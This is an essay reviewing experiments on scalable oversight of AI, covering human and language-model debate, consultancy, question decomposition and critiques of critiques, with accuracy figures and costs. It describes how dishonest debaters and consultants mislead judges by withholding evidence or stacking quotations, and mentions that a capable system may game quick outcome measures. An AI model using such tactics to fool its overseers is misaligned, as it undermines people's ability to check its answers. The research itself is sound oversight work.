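Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested debate with opening statements only and no replies. They used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question they kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Freelance writers read the story, argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters (about 90 words) and chose up to three quotations to support it. Judges then had 90 seconds to choose an answer and could see the arguments, the quotations and the story.

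Because the format had no replies or questions, writers and judges didn't have to work at the same time, which removed the waiting that had stalled Ought's trees. A writer needed about an hour to read a story and write its 14 or so arguments, or about four minutes per argument. The median judge took 57 seconds. The published collection has 2,944 arguments on 1,472 questions, 30 times the number of trees in Ought's argument-checking experiment.

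With the story alone, judges were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised accuracy to between 72% and 74%. Adding the arguments as well lowered it to between 68% and 72%.

Parrish and colleagues saw no clear effect of the arguments and gave no confidence interval, but a rough one can be estimated. Three people judged each question in each condition. Even if those three always agreed, so that each question counted only once, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about 3 points either way. This ignores differences between judges, though the judges rotated through all three conditions. Accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower with the arguments, so a benefit of more than two or three points is unlikely for judges in this position, a conclusion that Ought's 49 trees were too few to support.

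Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 51 said they used the arguments, while 21 said they ignored them from the start or stopped reading them after finding them too misleading. Judges also leaned towards the answer with more quotations, by about four percentage points per extra quotation, which a dishonest writer could exploit.

The first study included no replies to its arguments, so for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to rebut them. They also chose their judges more carefully, picking 32 of 144 applicants for a pilot and keeping the 16 who did best. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain.

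Reading the arguments and counter-arguments had no statistically significant effect on judges' performance. Under a mild penalty for wrong answers, judges were right 75% of the time with only the story and quotations, and 72% of the time when they could also read the arguments. Under a heavier penalty, which made it sensible to abstain below 75% confidence, they were right 67% of the time without the arguments and 65% with them, and wrong about 13% of the time in both conditions.

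This result is probably less precise than the first. Parrish and colleagues do not give the number of questions, and the degrees of freedom in their published test fit an analysis of only 13 judges, which could easily miss an effect of a few points. Poor writing doesn't obviously explain the result. Members of the research team rated the arguments and counter-arguments on four stories at more than 7 out of 10 on average, and found that at least 85% of the counter-arguments responded to their target. The raters also noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were debatable. Ought had run into the same difficulty with its film reviews.

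### Practised debaters against a single adviser

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) kept the stories but changed nearly everything else. They hired 19 people, most with experience in competitive debating. Twelve were undergraduates on the NYU debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the work, says the group hired "half of the NYU debate team", so a study several times larger would have had to recruit elsewhere.

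The judges could not open the story. The debaters could, and they could show the judge short, verified quotations. Both wrote opening statements at the same time, using up to 750 characters each (about 130 words), of which 250 could be quotation. The judge then asked questions, gave a probability for each answer, and either ended the debate or paid a small penalty for another round. The judge's score was

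$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the final probability on the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once, with 50% on each answer, scores −1. One who continues twice and ends 90% sure scores −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong, so overconfidence is expensive.

One debate was about *The Cool War*, a spy story in which a Russian agent, Pashkov, sells weapons to some Cubans. One debater claimed that Pashkov wanted scapegoats for a plan of his own, and the other that he wanted to make trouble for the United States. The second debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favoured any disturbance close to the United States, and the judge moved to 70% for that debater's answer. The first debater then showed that Pashkov had stolen an invoice from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car, where it incriminated them. The second debater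 did not contest this, and the judge ended 99% sure of the scapegoat answer, which was correct. In another session on the same question, with a single human adviser, the judge chose the wrong answer.

Michael and colleagues compare debate with a single-adviser condition they call consultancy. One expert, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half of the time. The judge can question the consultant for as many rounds as seem worthwhile, with the same text limit per round as in a debate. Consultancy therefore measures how well a judge can do by questioning one unreliable expert, and any improvement from debate should come from adding an opponent. Consultancy resembles OpenAI's single-explanation baseline of 2019, except that the judge can ask questions.

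Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. Judges' average score in consultancies was −1.24, worse than if they had stopped at the outset and reported 50%. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time.

The difference is promising but imprecise. The percentages correspond to 130 and 71 correct verdicts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 21 points. One more wrong verdict among the debates would have raised p to about 0.06. By the formula used for Ought's trees, reliably detecting a gap of this size takes about 256 sessions per condition. Some sessions shared a story or a question, but Michael and colleagues found little sign that this mattered. The difference remained statistically significant after adjusting for which judge took part (p = 0.049).

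The timing of the sessions is a bigger concern. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers developed consultancy only in June, after participants had practiced debating for months. Judges may have done worse in consultancies partly because they were still learning how to question a consultant. Consultancy is also a harsh baseline. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of training an AI system on human ratings, so the consultant sets out to mislead the judge half of the time, which an ordinary adviser would not do. A second expert would probably add less if the first were mostly honest.

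Irving and Askell had hoped to find unusually good "superjudges". The best two judges here made no mistakes in 36 debates between them, which hints at such ability. But if each judged 18, someone of average accuracy would have a perfect record about 4% of the time, so one such record among 19 judges would be unsurprising. To tell skill from luck, the researchers would have needed to test the same two people on new debates.

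Better players might have avoided some of the 24 wrong verdicts in debates. In 11 of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In a third of them, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could correct the latest mistake. Requiring one more round would fix the judges' haste with little extra effort. Giving debaters more practice is less certain to help, because dishonest debaters would also get better at lying.

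### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, returned to using several levels of checking. They proposed that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that the same holds at each further level. Their first experiments used only people. The 32 participants were graduates, mostly full-time data annotators, and worked on 320 multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations in English, Chinese, mathematics and reasoning.

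Each chain began with two people answering a question and explaining their reasoning. Two critics then read both answers, and each wrote a critique and chose their own answer. At the next level, someone compared the two critiques, made a final choice and explained it. On the mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for the first answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. On the English questions, which were hard for most participants, it rose from 49% to 58% and then 61%. A third level of critique, which the researchers tried only on these two subjects, reached 94% in mathematics and 67% in English.

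Much of this gain could come from extra work. A critique of critiques uses five pieces of work, including the final one, and people usually do better with five attempts than with one. Wen and colleagues compared critiques of critiques with majority votes that took about the same effort. Averaged over the five sets of questions, their accuracy was 4.5 percentage points higher than that of a vote among five separate answers, but only 1.6 points higher than that of a vote among three critiques. The second gap amounts to five questions out of 320. If the verdicts were independent samples, each comparison would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Comparing the verdicts question by question might narrow that margin, but the evidence for adding another level of criticism, rather than more critics, is weak.

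Wen and colleagues also compared the critiques with naive voting, which combines the earlier answers without any new analysis. This baseline is weaker than it looks, because at the first level it combines only two answers and breaks ties at random, so on average it is exactly as accurate as one answer.

The experiment also left out the two things that make oversight hard in Ought's and OpenAI's schemes, since nobody had to defend a wrong answer and everyone could read the full question and the earlier work. A critic who wants to mislead might hide errors in the same ways as a dishonest debater. The experiment had no such critics, so it is better evidence about how colleagues can review each other's honest work.

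### What the larger samples cost

The table sets the four studies side by side. The confidence intervals are rough calculations from the published percentages.

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 writers, 194 judges | 10 to 12 writers, 16 judges | 19, in both roles | 32, in all roles |
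| Hourly pay | Writers $21, judges about $16 | Writers $20 | – | – |
| Screening | Writers: trial task. Judges: 90% on a reading test | Writers: trial task. Judges: best half of a pilot | Mostly experienced debaters | Graduates, mostly full-time annotators |
| Training | Worked examples, feedback | Feedback between rounds | Feedback after each session, group reviews | Written guidelines, feedback sessions |
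| Time per argument | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | – | 10 to 18 minutes per answer or critique |
| Time per judgment | 57 seconds (limit 90) | Limit 5 minutes | Judge decides when to stop | 10 to 16 minutes (limit 20) |
| Sample | 1,472 questions | – | 154 debates, 96 consultancies | 320 questions |
| Effect on accuracy | Adding arguments to quotations: −2 to −5 points (±3) | Adding arguments to quotations: −2 to −3 points | Debate over consultancy: +10 points (0 to 21) | Critique of critiques over a vote among five answers: +4.5 points (±6) |
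| Total labour or cost (estimate) | $11,000 in pay | – | – | 1,000 participant-hours |

The $11,000 consists of about $5,700 for writers and the same for judges, assuming three people judged every published question in every condition. The total excludes qualification tests, pilot judges and platform fees, and comes to about $8 per question, whereas a three-level trial under Ought's Most Interesting Branch would have cost about $260. The 1,000 hours come from the average times Wen and colleagues report and the number of answers and critiques per question that best fits their percentages. Ought's volunteers in 2018 had worked about a tenth as long.

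Trials became cheap because nobody had to wait for a reply and no question led to further questions, but decomposition depends on those further questions. If a writer misrepresents a quotation in a 90-word argument, the first judge has about a minute to notice, and no second judge examines the quotation. Each of the thousand trials contained only the first step of the process that Ought had wanted to study.

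The NYU debaters could pursue a disputed point for as long as the judge wanted, and Michael and colleagues got a fairly clear result from 19 people. To save labour, two or three participants would read a story and debate several questions about it while the others judged, with nobody judging the same story twice. The researchers also set aside hours each week for debating so that participants didn't wait days for a turn. Even so, the work took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results, which the researchers attributed to design, engineering and logistics.

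Their result applies to one kind of task. Debaters settled these questions after revealing only 3.5% of the story on average, so the decisive evidence usually fitted into a few quotations. This may be why Michael and colleagues had no significant problem with the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano had encountered in physics, since few questions about the plot of a short story depend on dozens of steps.

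### What the null results of 2022 count against

One defence of debate is that the exchanges in 2022 were too short, since a debater who expects no reply can lie safely. The two-turn study answers this objection only in part. The writers of its opening arguments wrote them for the earlier study, where nobody would reply, and had no chance to defend them afterwards. The threat of exposure therefore could not have made them more honest. In the NYU debates of 2023, a debater always had to expect another round.

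Length by itself is a weaker explanation. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a study with AI debaters, reports that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. More reading time did not help the human judges either. In a pilot for the single-turn study, judges who had arguments to read were almost equally accurate with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. The two-turn study allowed five minutes and led to the same conclusion.

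The judge's access to the story probably matters more. A judge who can search the text for a name may find the answer without help, and has good reason to distrust two strangers when one of them is certainly wrong. In 2023, judges could learn about the story only through the debaters, which is closer to the situation the schemes are meant for.

Limited training may also have contributed to the weaker results in 2022. The 2022 writers spent four or five minutes on an argument, while the 2023 debaters had competition experience and reviewed their mistakes together. But the debaters, judges, format, access to the story and baseline all changed at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from skill.

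The change of baseline could explain the apparent conflict between the studies. In 2022, judges in the comparison condition already had quotations chosen by writers for both answers, which is a large part of what a debate provides. The null result concerns what the writers' prose added to those quotations. Compared with the story alone, the quotations and arguments together raised accuracy by one to five points. In 2023, judges in the comparison condition heard from only one side, and in 52% of the consultancies that went wrong, a dishonest consultant had withheld the key evidence. Debate might help mainly because the second expert supplies the missing quotation, in which case all three results could be right.

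Michael and colleagues suggest instead that a claim becomes more believable when an opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't. Their debaters quoted less of the story than their consultants did, yet judges learned more. They did not test this against the simpler explanation. A test would need new judges who cannot open the story and who see only the quotations from both debaters, without the arguments. If those judges were also right about 84% of the time, the arguments would have added little. The transcripts already exist, so the test would mainly require a few minutes of a new judge's time for each debate.

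## Language models in the participants' roles, 2020 to 2026

Ought never published a reason for ending its human-only experiments. Within a year it was building software around language models, and by 2022 a model could fill every role in a question tree. A tree that would have cost thousands of dollars in wages could then run in minutes for perhaps $20. People still had to supply questions with trusted answers. They also had to judge whenever the claim was about human judges, because model judges responded differently to the same kinds of argument.

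### Ought's change of direction

Ought (2020) mentioned briefly that it had ended the experiments at the end of 2019. It had since built Elicit, an application for judgmental forecasting, which relies more on people's judgement than on statistical models of past data.

Ought may have stopped the experiments because trees took too long and contractors' strategies weren't improving. This is a guess, but it is more likely than the other explanations. Participants' wages are an unlikely reason, since participants had received at most 14% of a year's spending. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) does say that "human work is too expensive", which is the closest Ought came to an explanation, but the remark is about supplying good reasoning to everyone who needs a forecast, and Ought did not connect it to the experiments. GPT-3 doesn't explain the decision either, since OpenAI released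 it in mid-2020, about six months after the experiments stopped.

In the first version of Elicit, users themselves split a forecast into smaller questions and entered probabilities, which the software turned into a distribution. Ought hoped that language models would eventually suggest whole decompositions for users to accept or reject, but it still called factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate "yet unproven". Ought was testing a research assistant based on GPT-3 by December 2020, according to LessWrong's *Ought*, a list of forum posts about the organisation. Elicit became a tool for finding and reading academic papers, and later a separate company.

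By April 2022 Ought had made a fuller argument for decomposition in *The spectrum* (2022), better known as "Supervise Process, not Outcomes". It contrasts two ways of training a system. Developers can adjust the whole system until its final results score well, or they can build it from steps that a person can understand and check one by one. Ought preferred the second approach because, as Christiano and colleagues had argued in 2018, results can take years to arrive and a capable system may game quicker measures. The approach works only if long tasks can be split into short ones that make sense on their own, and Ought did not cite its human experiments as evidence that they can. It also conceded that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had outperformed systems built from hand-designed parts.

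Ought kept the context limit after language models replaced the human participants. Stuhlmüller explained that Ought still divided reasoning into steps that don't share the larger context because this forces the written reasoning to be complete. Each step has to be given the facts it relies on.

### The price of a tree

In Ought's 2019 game, every question needed a judge and two experts. A language model can write an honest answer in one call (a single request to the model) and a misleading answer in another. In a third call, it can read both answers and either pick a winner or write sub-questions for further calls.

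If language models replace the experts, researchers don't need to find people who know a subject well and can also lie about it. The same model can argue both sides, which makes them more evenly matched than two contractors would be. For cross-examination, a researcher can give a fresh copy of the model the transcript up to the disputed statement, instead of having a partner wait outside the room.

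Replacing the judge with a model solves Ought's problem of participants who had seen other parts of the tree. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless the software passes it on, so one model can supply all 259 judges for a three-level tree. Calls can also run at the same time, which avoids waiting days for participants to log in. Ought (2022) released ICE, a free software library for writing and inspecting such chains of calls. The accompanying tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer*, covers recursive question-answering, debate and the checking of individual steps.

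The table gives a rough estimate of the saving. Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. The estimate is based on calls that each read 2,000 tokens and write 300, at assumed prices of $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, or 2.9 cents a call. Wages are based on the earlier assumption of 15 minutes per assignment at $25 an hour.

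| Trial | Assignments | Wages | Model charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Interesting Branch, three levels | 42 | $260 | $1.20 |
| Full tree, two levels | 129 | $810 | $3.70 |
| Full tree, three levels | 777 | $4,860 | $23 |
| Full tree, three levels, three workers per assignment | 2,331 | $14,600 | $68 |

Two hundred full three-level trees would cost about $4,500 with language models, compared with $970,000 with people. Models that reason at length before answering write much more text, which could multiply the charges by ten, but they would still be far below wages.

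The saving in time is larger. When judges ask all their questions at once, a three-level tree has 11 steps that must happen in order. If a model takes ten seconds per step, the tree finishes in under two minutes. A two-level tree whose judges ask one question at a time has 128 such steps, which would take models about 21 minutes, or people 128 days if they need a day for each hand-over.

Steps done by a language model are inexpensive but can still be wrong. In a comment on Elicit's accuracy, Stuhlmüller wrote that training had reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, which he called unacceptable. If each of 43 answers in a tree had an independent 10% chance of misrepresenting its source, only about 1% of trees would contain no misrepresentations, though many of the errors might not affect the top answer. Asking the same model three times is a weaker safeguard than asking three people, because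 the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

### Whole books in small pieces

In an early large test of decomposition with models, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise entire novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). The group included Long Ouyang and Paul Christiano, who had both worked on the human debates. A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries until only one was left. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries at each level.

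A person who compares two summaries near the top of the tree needs all the summaries beneath them. Wu and colleagues wrote that producing these with people would be "prohibitively expensive". Their limits on summary length imply passages of very roughly 500 to 1,000 words, so a 100,000-word book has 100 to 200 of them. By their timings, reading and summarising each passage takes 6.5 minutes, so the bottom level alone would take 11 to 22 participant-hours. One person needed a little over 13 hours to read and summarise the whole book.

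In this task, decomposition saves little or no labour if people do every step, but a great deal if a model does every step except the one being checked, because the person's part then takes minutes.

The project still required a large amount of human labour. It collected about 100,000 examples and comparisons to train the model, and Wu and colleagues estimated that people could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books in the same time. At 13 hours per book, that is up to 26,000 hours, or more than three years of work for Ought's players at their October 2019 pace.

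Testing the result also took many hours of human work. Wu and colleagues picked 40 popular books published in 2020, had two people read and summarise each one, and asked them to rate the model's summaries. At 13 hours each, the 80 readings come to more than 1,000 hours, or 26 per book. A whole trial takes about that long in Ought's thought experiment with one level of delegation, but here the time only gets people to know the book well enough to judge the summaries.

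They needed recent books because older ones might have been in GPT-3's training data. In a separate test, GPT-3 answered questions about published stories and films extremely well without seeing any summary. An experimenter who overlooked this could credit decomposition with answers that came from the training data. Ought had a related problem with contractors who had seen too much of the same tree.

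The best model's summaries were sensible but on average much worse than those written by people. Slightly more than 5% scored six out of seven, which human summaries also sometimes did. Ratings were lower for whole books than for any of the steps, because errors accumulated from one step to the next. One passage in *Pride and Prejudice* mentions a request for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A human worker with the same context limit could easily make that mistake.

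The study used a program to choose where to divide the task, so it left out the part of decomposition that gave Ought's participants the most trouble. Wu and colleagues called how far natural tasks can be divided an open question and referred readers to Ought.

### Questions about research papers

Ought's later work did require someone to design how the task was divided. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues wanted a model to identify the placebo in a medical trial. Their first version found the most relevant section of the paper and then asked what the placebo was. They ran it on papers with known answers, looked through the model calls to find the one that had failed, and repaired that step. One possible repair is to list every experiment in the paper and then ask about each separately.

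On papers held back for testing, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on the placebo question, from 53% to 70% on whether patients had followed their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. These gains are far larger than the five-point difference between one-step and two-level arguments in Ought's film-review experiment.

These results don't measure the same thing, though. Reppert and colleagues also reworded instructions, changed the model's settings and gave it more context, so splitting the task accounts for an unknown part of the improvement. The results do show how much easier it had become to revise a method. ICE can record runs of hundreds to thousands of calls, and a developer can open any failed step and change it. In 2019, by contrast, one tree with 195 assignments had stayed open for two months.

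Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Press and others that when a language model answered every sub-question correctly, it still got the main question wrong about 40% of the time. A trial that scored only the sub-questions would have missed these errors. Reppert and colleagues note that writing out the reasoning and asking follow-up questions made such errors less common.

The human labour in this method goes into the developer's work and producing the correct answers. Reppert and colleagues always had the answers and used them to find what to repair. If no one can answer a question, a developer could still look for steps that seem wrong but could not measure whether a repair had helped.

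### Model debaters and human judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, adopted the set-up of the New York University debates but used models as the debaters. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model call selected the one that a judge would probably find most convincing.

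Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single consultant, and 60% with no expert. The NYU group had found 84% for debate and 74% for a single consultant, using human debaters. The ten-point gaps match partly by luck, since the earlier estimate was imprecise, but the match makes it harder to dismiss the NYU result as an accident of timing or of a few skilled students.

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges, kept 21 after training, and collected 6,476 judgements, 953 of them in the final test. The judges worked for more than 1,000 hours in total, or a little over nine minutes per judgement. At Ought's rate of $25 an hour, a trial with model debaters and a human judge would cost about $4, plus the charge for using the model. By comparison, the NYU group needed 19 people and most of a year to run 250 sessions.

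As in Ought's film-review experiment, the judgements provide less evidence than the same number of independent judgements would. The questions for the human study came from at most 200 stories, so several people judged the same question.

Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who read a finished transcript. This is surprising because OpenAI researchers' experience in 2019 had led them to think judges needed to ask questions. The subject matter may explain the difference, since one good quotation from a story can help a confused judge in a way that isn't possible in physics. For similar reading tasks, the result makes experiments cheaper, since researchers can generate all the transcripts in advance and judges can read them whenever they like.

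The most common cause of wrong verdicts was a weak case by the honest side, usually because it chose bad quotations, much as in the human debates at NYU. The judges were fairly good at knowing when they were right. For 65% of the questions, they were at least 75% confident in their verdict on a finished transcript, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

### Testing debaters of different skill

Irving and Askell wanted to know whether the honest debater wins when both sides are practised. Testing this requires debaters at several levels of skill, and training people to those levels takes months. Khan and colleagues instead created 20 debaters from four models by varying how many drafts each debater wrote or whether it revised its arguments after criticism.

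A model judged these debaters in a tournament that produced 80 win rates on a set of 291 questions. If each rate covers every question, that is about 23,000 debates. At nine minutes per debate, human readers would have needed about 3,600 hours to judge them all once.

Judges became more accurate as debaters became better at winning, because stronger debaters gained more from defending the right answer. When a lone consultant became more persuasive, however, judges made more mistakes. These results support the central claim of debate in a way that no human-only experiment had, because none had enough debaters to compare skill levels.

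Developers had trained these models to give answers that people rate highly, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the models a propensity for honesty. Debate may therefore have passed the test only because the models are poor liars. Irving and Askell had the same worry about human debaters who dislike lying. Running another 23,000 debates with the same models would not remove the problem.

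### What changes when a model judges

Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge, which allows a direct comparison with people.

| Judge's information | Human judges | Model judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| Debate | 88% | 76% | 12 points |
| Gain from debate over consultancy | 10 points | 22 points | |

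Debate was better than consultancy with both human and model judges, but its advantage was more than twice as large with the model judge. The model judge did little better than guessing with a single consultant, while people could often tell that something was wrong. A researcher who used only the model judge would have picked the right scheme but badly overestimated how much it would help human supervisors.

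Khan and colleagues selected the 21 people for agreeing with each other and explaining their answers well, so ordinary judges might have had results closer to the model's or made different errors.

The model judges were strongly biased towards answers in certain positions in the transcript and answers with longer arguments. Khan and colleagues had the model judge each debate twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and capped the number of words. These are good corrections for a model's biases, but they don't expose a person's belief bias or a crowd worker's haste. A model might also have correctly interpreted the question that misled the layperson in Irving and Askell's pilot.

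GPT-4-Turbo is an old model by 2026, so its 76% accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate a current model would be. But a stronger judge is not necessarily a better stand-in for a person. If a model can follow a hundred statements, a debate format may work with that model as judge but confuse human judges. Judging the obfuscated arguments of 2020 required a layperson to tell 99% confidence from 96%, and a model's success at that wouldn't show that a layperson could do it.

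Aher, Arriaga and Kalai proposed testing language models as simulated participants by using them to replicate well-known human studies, including the Milgram experiment on obedience. One purpose was to find "consistent distortions" in how a model imitates people. Applying this test to debate would mean giving people and models the same transcripts and comparing their mistakes as well as their scores, so researchers would still have to pay human participants.

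### Labour that models have not removed

Trusted answers remain expensive to create, although researchers can reuse them at almost no cost. Khan and colleagues took their questions from an existing collection, for which other people had already done the reading, and kept only those that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. Once such a collection is public, later models may train on it. Khan and colleagues checked for this by asking the model the questions without any story or arguments, and it answered 48% correctly, no better than guessing. Researchers must repeat this check for each new generation of models, and may need new questions.

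In harder subjects, experts have to write those questions and settle disputes about the answers. If a model writes a physics question, its answer and the arguments on both sides, it can repeat the same misunderstanding in all of them. OpenAI's researchers had already struggled with ambiguous physics puzzles.

Human judging is now the cheaper part of an experiment. By the formula used for the NYU debates, reliably detecting a ten-point advantage for debate over consultancy takes about 256 independent sessions in each condition. If the transcripts are already finished, 512 judgements at nine minutes each would take about 80 hours and cost about $2,000 at $25 an hour. But each judgement within a condition should concern a different question, so the experimenter would also need 512 good questions, or 256 if both conditions use the same ones.

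## Whether to test oversight schemes with people before capable models exist

Language models made question trees cheap about four years after Ought's first group sessions. Nobody in 2018 knew this would happen so soon. Researchers may again have to choose between testing a scheme with people now and waiting until someone builds the AI systems it needs.

In July 2019, Paul Christiano argued for early testing in an appeal for money and staff for Ought. He was one of its donors and sat on its board, and Ought (2020) lists a later gift from him of $900,000. He considered human experts a useful analogy for powerful AI systems, and thought developers might one day train such systems to replace the people in Ought's experiments. He wanted the experiments to work well at scale before any AI system could take part. He expected to learn enough from them to revise the scheme substantially or reject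 it while there was still room for error.

This argument needs four premises:

- A result with people would bear on future AI systems.
- Researchers can afford enough trials to learn something.
- When a trial fails, researchers can tell whether the fault lies in the scheme or in untrained players, poor software or too little time.
- The answer arrives early enough to change what developers build.

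All four are easier to defend for experiments on judges and liars than for experiments on whether a large group can think together.

### Do results with people carry over?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that companies already show how badly people split up intellectual work, and that this evidence is far cheaper than any experiment. In one of his examples, a lawyer who knows contract law works with a business owner who knows what the contract is for. He expected them to write a worse contract than an owner who also knew the law. Businesses have had centuries and plenty of incentive to solve this problem. If Wentworth is right, researchers could have predicted Ought's results without paying participants.

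Wei Dai, who had also questioned Ought's film-review results, replied that a firm differs from a tree of AI copies. Economists attribute much of the waste in organisations to their members' conflicting interests, which copies of one model need not have. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, added that copies have to work out only once how to cooperate well, while a firm has to teach its method to every new employee.

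These are good reasons not to judge amplification by the average company. But Shah's point also counts against experiments with contractors, who must learn the method one by one. If a group of contractors is slow, that might only show that people are slow to train. Wentworth accepted that people and copies differ in this way, and thought that if amplification depended so heavily on the difference, researchers should make testing amplification with people a high priority.

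The example of companies also doesn't settle the question that factored evaluation was meant to answer. A commenter replying to Christiano's appeal listed three things that institutions rely on: experts they already trust, someone who can follow an expert's explanation, or a chance to see how things turn out. The commenter knew of no institution that did well with none of them. An experimenter who knows the answer can withhold all three from the judge and still score the verdict.

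How well a result from tests with people carries over to the real scheme depends on whose behaviour it concerns. Evidence about judges carries over best, because the judge would be human there too. If a dishonest person can win with a trick, an AI system with at least that person's skill could use it too. Evidence about the workers in a question tree carries over worst, because AI copies would replace them.

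In a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought's own staff recalled that their findings had seemed "brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task" and unlikely to hold in later use. Choosing a task had felt to them about as hard as choosing the mechanism to test. Results may also depend on the judges, since someone who can spot a misleading quotation from an album review may be unable to assess a physics argument. Researchers could test each important finding again on an unrelated task before relying on it, which would roughly double the cost.

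### Can anyone afford enough trials?

In November 2020 Rafael Harth began a series of posts on the theory of factored cognition. In the comments under its introduction, *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020), he raised a difficulty with Shah: amplification might work even if nobody could ever demonstrate it on something like the hardest exercise in a textbook, with participants who had little time and had not read the book.

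Shah agreed. He did not expect a small number of people to solve such exercises without additional tricks, and he did not think Ought had expected it either.

Suppose one person needs 100 hours to learn the textbook, and splitting the work multiplies the labour by 12, a middle value from Ought's rough estimate for SAT questions. One exercise would then take 1,200 participant-hours and cost $30,000 at $25 an hour. Thirty exercises would cost $900,000, as much as Christiano's gift. The true multiple is probably higher, because later chapters depend on earlier ones and a worker who sees only one page can't easily use it.

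Even that would be tiny compared with the trees of workers that amplification is meant to approximate. If each worker can ask two sub-questions and each round of training adds one level to the tree, 99 rounds approximate a tree of $2^{100}$ workers, or about $10^{30}$. Shah expected imperfect training to multiply the effort by perhaps 100, which he considered small next to $10^{30}$. He didn't expect a group that large to reason the way one person does. It could succeed by something closer to brute force, and he thought this might already be true of a billion workers.

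A billion people working 15 minutes each would put in 250 million hours and earn $6.25 billion. At the pace of Ought's contractors in October 2019, the work would take about 32,000 years. The average Relay chain had seven turns.

The best reply to this objection is that software can multiply each person's work. Shah mentioned automatic decomposition and caching, in which a program stores an answer and reuses it when the same sub-question comes up again. Ought (2018) describes Affable, a program by its research engineer Derek Elkins that turned a person's answers into reusable code. Elkins tried it on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. After someone worked through two small expressions piece by piece, the program could evaluate every later one without further help.

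The demonstration worked because the lambda calculus has a few exact rules, and the two expressions together used all the rules that mattered. Questions about a film review rarely come up twice in the same form, so a program would have to judge when two questions are similar enough to share an answer. Mosaic and Relay had no such automation, but Ought ran them to gather evidence while it built more complete systems, and it expected later experiments to rely more on automation. Large trees therefore needed better software even before language models could do the work.

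Researchers can afford to test one step of a tree, or a debate, in which the judge follows only one path through the tree, but testing whether an enormous tree reaches answers that no individual could would cost too much.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

Before anyone had played Relay, Shah guessed that solving one of its harder puzzles in ten-minute turns would take more than 50 times as much labour as he would need alone, or over 250 hours and 1,500 players. Relay's players eventually spent a combined total of about a fifth of that time on 40 puzzles. Shah thought a puzzle that takes one person 45 minutes would be much more feasible.

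Shah was fairly hopeful about amplification but still expected Relay to struggle. Wentworth considered amplification hopeless and says he was telling Christiano by the summer of 2019 that Ought's experiments would inevitably fail. Because both predicted failure, a failure could not settle their disagreement about amplification.

Ought's staff had the same trouble with their own experiments. When one failed, they found it hard to tell whether the mechanism didn't work or they should have simplified the task further.

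The difficulty is partly theoretical. The idealised form of debate that Harth studied requires that there exist a decomposition of the right answer in which the judge can check every final piece. Amplification also requires the workers to *find* a good decomposition, so a group that gets stuck may have missed one that a better group would have found. Harth leaned against amplification for this reason and was cautiously optimistic about debate.

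Christiano's remedy was to recruit better players. He guessed that an hour from a very competent and committed contractor did as much good as a donation of $25 to $50, on top of the $25 wage. If he was right, it would have been worthwhile for Ought to pay such people two or three times the advertised rate. Using skilled players removes one explanation for a failure, but it doesn't show whether a task is too hard for anybody to split up. To find that out, experimenters need a comparison group of people working alone, which Relay lacked, and some easier tasks on which the method should succeed.

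Stuhlmüller thought it would be a mistake to add people before getting the method right. But he thought larger experiments would become necessary, and in early 2019 he expected to start longer ones with contractors within a month or two.

Ought's experience in 2019 mostly supports Stuhlmüller. It increased the hours before it had a method worth repeating, and had to go back to single-layer trees. One can still object that a team that waits for a perfect method never collects any data. A sensible rule would be to scale up once two successive rounds have used the same instructions and scoring, and to give up or change the task if that hasn't happened by a date fixed in advance.

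### Why a dishonest win can be more informative than a failed trial

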